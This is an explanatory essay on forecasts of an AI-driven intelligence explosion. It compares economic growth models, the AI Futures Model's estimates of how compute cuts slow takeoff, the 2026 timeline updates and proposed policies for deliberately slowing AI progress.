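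Historically, growth has come from automating more tasks, not just from improving machines on tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

Long-run growth depends on whether people must always do some of the tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the intermediate case, as in Tadepalli's model, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth explodes only if Φ, a measure of feedback, also exceeds 1.

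Jones and Tonetti estimate that Φ is 0.95 if AI continues the historical pattern and 2.06 if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Even at 0.95, growth would rise towards 19% a year, but so slowly that incomes in 2060 would be only 13% above the present trend.

Stronger weak links would not by themselves prevent a software explosion. With σ at 0.3, Tadepalli's central estimate of capability returns falls from 3.45 to 1.9. Even if tasks couldn't replace one another at all, it would be about 1.4. The two models' results differ so much mainly because of the speeds of automation they assume. In Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario, the share of tasks left to people initially shrinks about 4% a year, compared with 69% for AI research in Tadepalli's model. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the 4% rate could fall to about 1.75% before Φ dropped below 1.

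Their estimate of the historical rate of automation, 1.7% a year, is close to that threshold and not very reliable. They made it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, and they call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the estimated advantage of machines over people in annual productivity growth in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

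Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. It puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, up from almost 10% in their March version, and predicts at least 30%. Growth that fast would require AI to take over physical work quickly too, and time horizons on software tasks provide little evidence about that.

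A software explosion could therefore happen years before the whole economy sped up much. Jones warns that the dangers might arrive sooner than the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one weak link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

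## What full takeoff simulations do when their inputs are slowed

Full takeoff simulations combine mechanisms that simpler models treat separately. They model growth in compute, staff and algorithms as AI takes over a growing share of the research, and calculate when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. Slowing the inputs mostly delays takeoff or makes it last longer. In the AI Futures Model, the most detailed of these simulations, cutting a company's research compute to a tenth makes takeoff about six times slower.

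### Distance and speed

Tom Davidson built an early simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. The accompanying *Takeoff speeds report* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if adapting to the AI would be profitable and take less than a year, and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does the task.

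The model ranks AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them, so the length of takeoff depends on the gap in effective compute between two systems and how fast effective compute grows. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* asks three questions: how much more compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system, how much AI speeds up its own progress, and what obstacles slow that progress. For example, if the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. Halving the log growth rate, to tenfold every two years, makes it eight years. But if the 100% system needs only 100 times as much, takeoff lasts four years even at the slower rate. Being unsure of the gap by a factor of two on a log scale therefore makes the length of takeoff as uncertain as not knowing whether growth will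 halve.

A shorter takeoff can also start later. Davidson points out that if the difficulty of human-level AI is fixed, a faster takeoff means that human-level AI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The predicted date is therefore very sensitive to how fast the inputs grow.

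Davidson's model covers the whole economy, while later ones concentrate on AI research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how fast takeoff would be in *AI 2027*. They estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of hardware and no help from AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Time if the speed-up stayed at its starting value | Gap between median dates |
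|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 10 months | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 9 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months | 5 months |

In this forecast, AI does 118 years of human research in about 13 months. The forecast already assumes that training compute stops growing once takeoff starts, so such a halt can't slow it down. The length of takeoff depends much more on the estimates of how much AI speeds up research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland based on reasoning about the research process and on surveys of AI researchers. If AI never did better than the initial fivefold speed-up, the same research would take about 24 years. If the speed-ups stayed as forecast but every step took people a hundred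 times as long, takeoff would last about a century.

The forecast's ranges are extremely wide. For the last step alone, the 80% interval for people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so even this forecast, known for predicting a fast takeoff, left at least a 10% chance that takeoff wouldn't finish this century.

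### Coding, judgment and feedback

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model has three stages, and in the first, AI takes over coding. The model's original version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. The calculation allows for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

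The second stage concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but better taste makes each one more useful. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researchers and the company no longer needs people for research.

The third stage is the feedback loop. By then, compute for experiments is scarce and further improvements in coding hardly matter. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the fastest runs, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's capabilities quicker than the last. In other runs the explosion fails, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more compute.

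With Eli Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automation of coding within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out. A slow software takeoff would leave time for those chip improvements to arrive.

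A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post about the model objected to treating taste as a general ability. The reader argued that researchers acquire taste by running experiments, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If the reader is right, a compute shortage would slow the growth of taste as well as reduce the number of experiments, and the model would underestimate the shortage's effect.

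### Cutting compute to a tenth

Simulations used to multiply all the compute a company had ever spent on training by the efficiency of its latest software. With that formula, a new algorithm instantly improves every training run the company has already done. In reality, the company benefits only after it trains a model with the new algorithm.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the AI Futures Model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A similar requirement barely changed the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Halstead still suspected that the AI Futures Model was missing some steps that can't be hurried, so he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last at least six months whatever the simulation produced.

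The change also lets the model estimate what happens if a company suddenly loses most of its chips. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes the calculation. Let E be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, T the amount of computing it does for training each year, and S the efficiency of its software:

yearly increase in E = T × S

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

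As before, β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. The company has to cut its training, experiments and AI researchers by the same factor, and its compute then stays fixed. The comparison company's inputs also stop growing but don't fall.

Right after a tenfold cut, E grows a tenth as fast as before. The slowdown then eases. The company keeps its best model, and its software still improves, because ten times less compute doesn't usually mean ten times less research effort. Eventually takeoff settles at a pace N times slower than it would have been without the cut:

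N = (k × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls. If β is close to zero, N is k. If β is very large, software hardly improves and takeoff slows by the full factor of ten. For example, if research effort falls 3.6-fold and β is 1, so that doubling the efficiency of software halves the speed of further progress, then N is 6.

With the AI Futures Project's ranges for these parameters, the median slowdown is about sixfold (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). The median hardly depends on when during takeoff the cut comes. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all the coding, the median is about fivefold.

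If a second tenfold cut in compute had the same effect as the first, a hundredfold cut would make takeoff about 36 times slower, so a one-year takeoff would last about 36 years. By the same formula, a company's compute would have to fall by a factor of about 370 to slow takeoff a hundredfold. These cuts are much larger than the tenfold cuts in the simulations, and the relationship between compute and research effort may be different at that scale.

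The main source of uncertainty about N is how fast software is improving now. The second is how strongly software progress depends on compute for experiments, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers. Losing human researchers matters much less, because compute for experiments has almost all the weight in the model's research effort during takeoff, and people contribute less and less as AI takes over the research. In this respect the model comes close to the assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that labour doesn't matter at all.

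The analysis may underestimate the slowdown because it treats training as one continuous run. If a company had to start from scratch to use a new type of model, it would have to repeat years of training with a tenth of the compute.

The length of the delay depends on how much of takeoff is left. One commenter used a similar method to model military strikes that destroyed 90% of the leading developer's compute and damaged the supply chain. In this model, early strikes delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but strikes shortly before the end of its training delayed it by only six months.

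### Turning a pace into a date

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, so the pace of real events can be compared with the scenario's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, with more data, their estimate had risen to 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

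Dividing the time from publication to a predicted event by the pace gives the new time to that event. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has takeoff lasting throughout 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, those become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo give. The table extends the calculation to other speeds.

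| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Start of takeoff | End of takeoff | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 | 12 months |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 10% | 2042 | 2052 | 10 years |
| 1% | 2200 | 2300 | 100 years |

A modest slowdown delays takeoff more than it lengthens it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, takeoff starts seven months late and lasts four months longer. This assumes that takeoff slows by the same factor as progress in the years before it. But people do most of the research in those years, so the pace of progress then is only indirect evidence of how fast AI improves when AI does the research.

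Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. When they put this slowdown into the AI Futures Model, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of from late 2027 to mid-2029. It started roughly half a year later and lasted two years instead of about a year and a half.

The pace is a rough average of very different measures. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was well behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The estimated effect of AI on software research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting size. Averaging all the predictions without first grouping them into categories would have raised the pace in February from about 65% to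 75%.

The project's forecasts have changed with its estimates of these inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier, so faster progress made takeoff start sooner without changing its length much.

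The August update added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as productive, that the gain above normal productivity was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automation of coding in May 2028. If each doubling took ten months instead, the date would be early 2030. If the gain doubled a hundredth as fast, it would be about 2203.

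Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolations of time horizons, programmers' productivity and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same person chose the parameters for all three extrapolations.

### Curves that arrive almost regardless of where they start

In 2025, a critic argued that the earlier model used in *AI 2027* to predict when takeoff would begin had a formula that gave almost the same answer whatever the evidence. Such a formula can make a forecast look robust even when the evidence for it is weak. In some of the model's runs, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the one before, so the horizon reached infinity on a fixed date.

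Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings can't take more than 45 months in total, however many there are. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of ten working years from different starting points.

| Time horizon at the start | Doublings always take 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
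| One hour | 64 months | 35 months |
| One minute | 91 months | 40 months |
| One second | 117 months | 42 months |
| One millionth of a second | 207 months | 45 months |

If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last, an AI that can only do tasks lasting a millionth of a second would reach ten-year tasks less than a year later than an AI that can already do hour-long tasks. The date the formula gives therefore barely depends on how capable AI is today, so a forecaster who varies the starting horizon and gets almost the same date each time has learned little about how certain that date is.

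The formula is much more sensitive to speed. If the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, every figure in the last column would double, and at a hundredth of the speed the 35 months would become almost three centuries. Removing the acceleration also makes a large difference, as the middle column shows. The critic's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't mean the model would predict an explosion however slow progress was.

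According to the critic, the forecaster behind the model accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about methods. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since acknowledged an error in a curve they published on a graph. In February 2026, they assessed that time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace of that curve but 104% of the pace of a central run of the actual model, so whether progress looks behind or ahead of schedule depends on which one it is compared with.

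The AI Futures Project still defends accelerating doublings. It argues that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point. Kokotajlo illustrates this with two lines that show how much a person and an AI achieve as they spend longer on a task. The AI starts ahead, but the person eventually overtakes it. The time horizon is where the lines cross. As AI gets better at long tasks, its line becomes steeper, and once it is as steep as the person's, the lines never cross.

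A reader replied that an AI can be superhuman without an infinite horizon. A software engineer might do ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI that can reliably do ten-year tasks already outperforms any individual. Chess programs beat every human player without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. Another reader pointed out that better computers have helped engineers design better chips for decades, yet chip density kept growing at the same exponential rate.

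These replies show that a forecast doesn't have to assume accelerating doublings. The AI Futures Project also relies on them less than it used to. It added the method based on programmers' productivity partly because people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the time horizon curve. The newer method is more sensitive to current evidence. If AI currently made programmers only 4% more productive, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the method would forecast the automation of coding in about April 2030 instead of May 2028.

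### The update of November 2026

The forecasts changed sharply in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR combined many tests into a single score and found that the score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The article says METR then guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up.

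In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. By the new estimate, AI's contribution is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

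They checked the result with several simpler methods. One extends the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line, which would bring it level with the best human researchers between July and September 2027. At half that growth rate, AI would reach that level between spring and summer 2028. At a tenth of the rate it would do so between 2033 and 2035, and at a hundredth between about 2093 and 2110.

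Other methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November. In many of those runs, AI's research taste was already good by September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May gave later dates, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of the runs that meet the first condition.

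The evidence for the update is weaker than these precise dates suggest. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the increase in speed ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution would be between 1.1-fold and 2.5-fold, and the low end would not have been surprising. METR also found that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but its evidence for this is redacted.

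Lifland and his co-authors have looked into why their model was wrong but haven't reached strong conclusions. The same model produced the estimate that a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff six times slower, so that estimate deserves some caution too. It is probably more reliable than the model's dates, because it depends mainly on how research responds to compute and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and much less on when takeoff begins.

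### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project also used the model to study deliberate slowdowns in *How to pace the US frontier*. In it, companies that have automated coding must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, for an effective total of 10%.

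*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. If the company cut that share to 10%, a 6.4-fold reduction, takeoff would be about 4.2 times slower. This estimate uses the formula for sudden cuts, with the same parameters that make a tenfold cut slow takeoff sixfold. In one AI Futures Project example, it takes a year and a half to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. With this slowdown, it would take about six years.

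A country acting alone probably couldn't keep up a slowdown for that long. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would catch up in about a year, so a slowdown by the US alone could gain about a year at most.

Different rules also slow different parts of takeoff. A cap on the share of compute adds the most time while AI is still relatively weak. Starting the cap earlier mainly delays the automation of coding and does less to lengthen the takeoff that follows. The project would prefer the extra time late in takeoff, when it considers the risks greatest and more capable AI could help with safety research.

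Another proposed rule would do more at that stage. It would let companies use an AI model for research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would hinder research little while progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one, but during a fast takeoff such a model would be far behind. Each generation of AI would have to wait nine months before helping to build the next, which would limit the speed of the feedback loop. People who doubt that a fast takeoff is possible should therefore expect the rule to have little effect.

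Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have auditors check the figures, and shift compute away from making AI more capable. They estimate that capping that use at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. For their example company, the cap would mean a 4.3-fold cut, for which the formula gives a threefold slowdown. That slowdown would delay the explosion by about a year if it was otherwise six months away, which is close to what their colleagues forecast in November, and by four years if it was two years away.

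The most ambitious proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends, but does not predict, that the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. The ten-year delay is set by the political agreement and was not predicted by the model.

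Under the plan, the two countries pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion would begin but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The extra compute could help make AI safer, but it would make the explosion much faster if the agreement broke down. If the formula works in the other direction, ten times as much compute would shorten a one-year takeoff to about two months, although training new models might take too long for that.

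The AI Futures Project recognises the danger, and its plan includes a threat to destroy compute, meant to deter either country from breaking the agreement. An alternative would restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, and there would be no stockpile of chips to speed up an explosion later. One supporter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.
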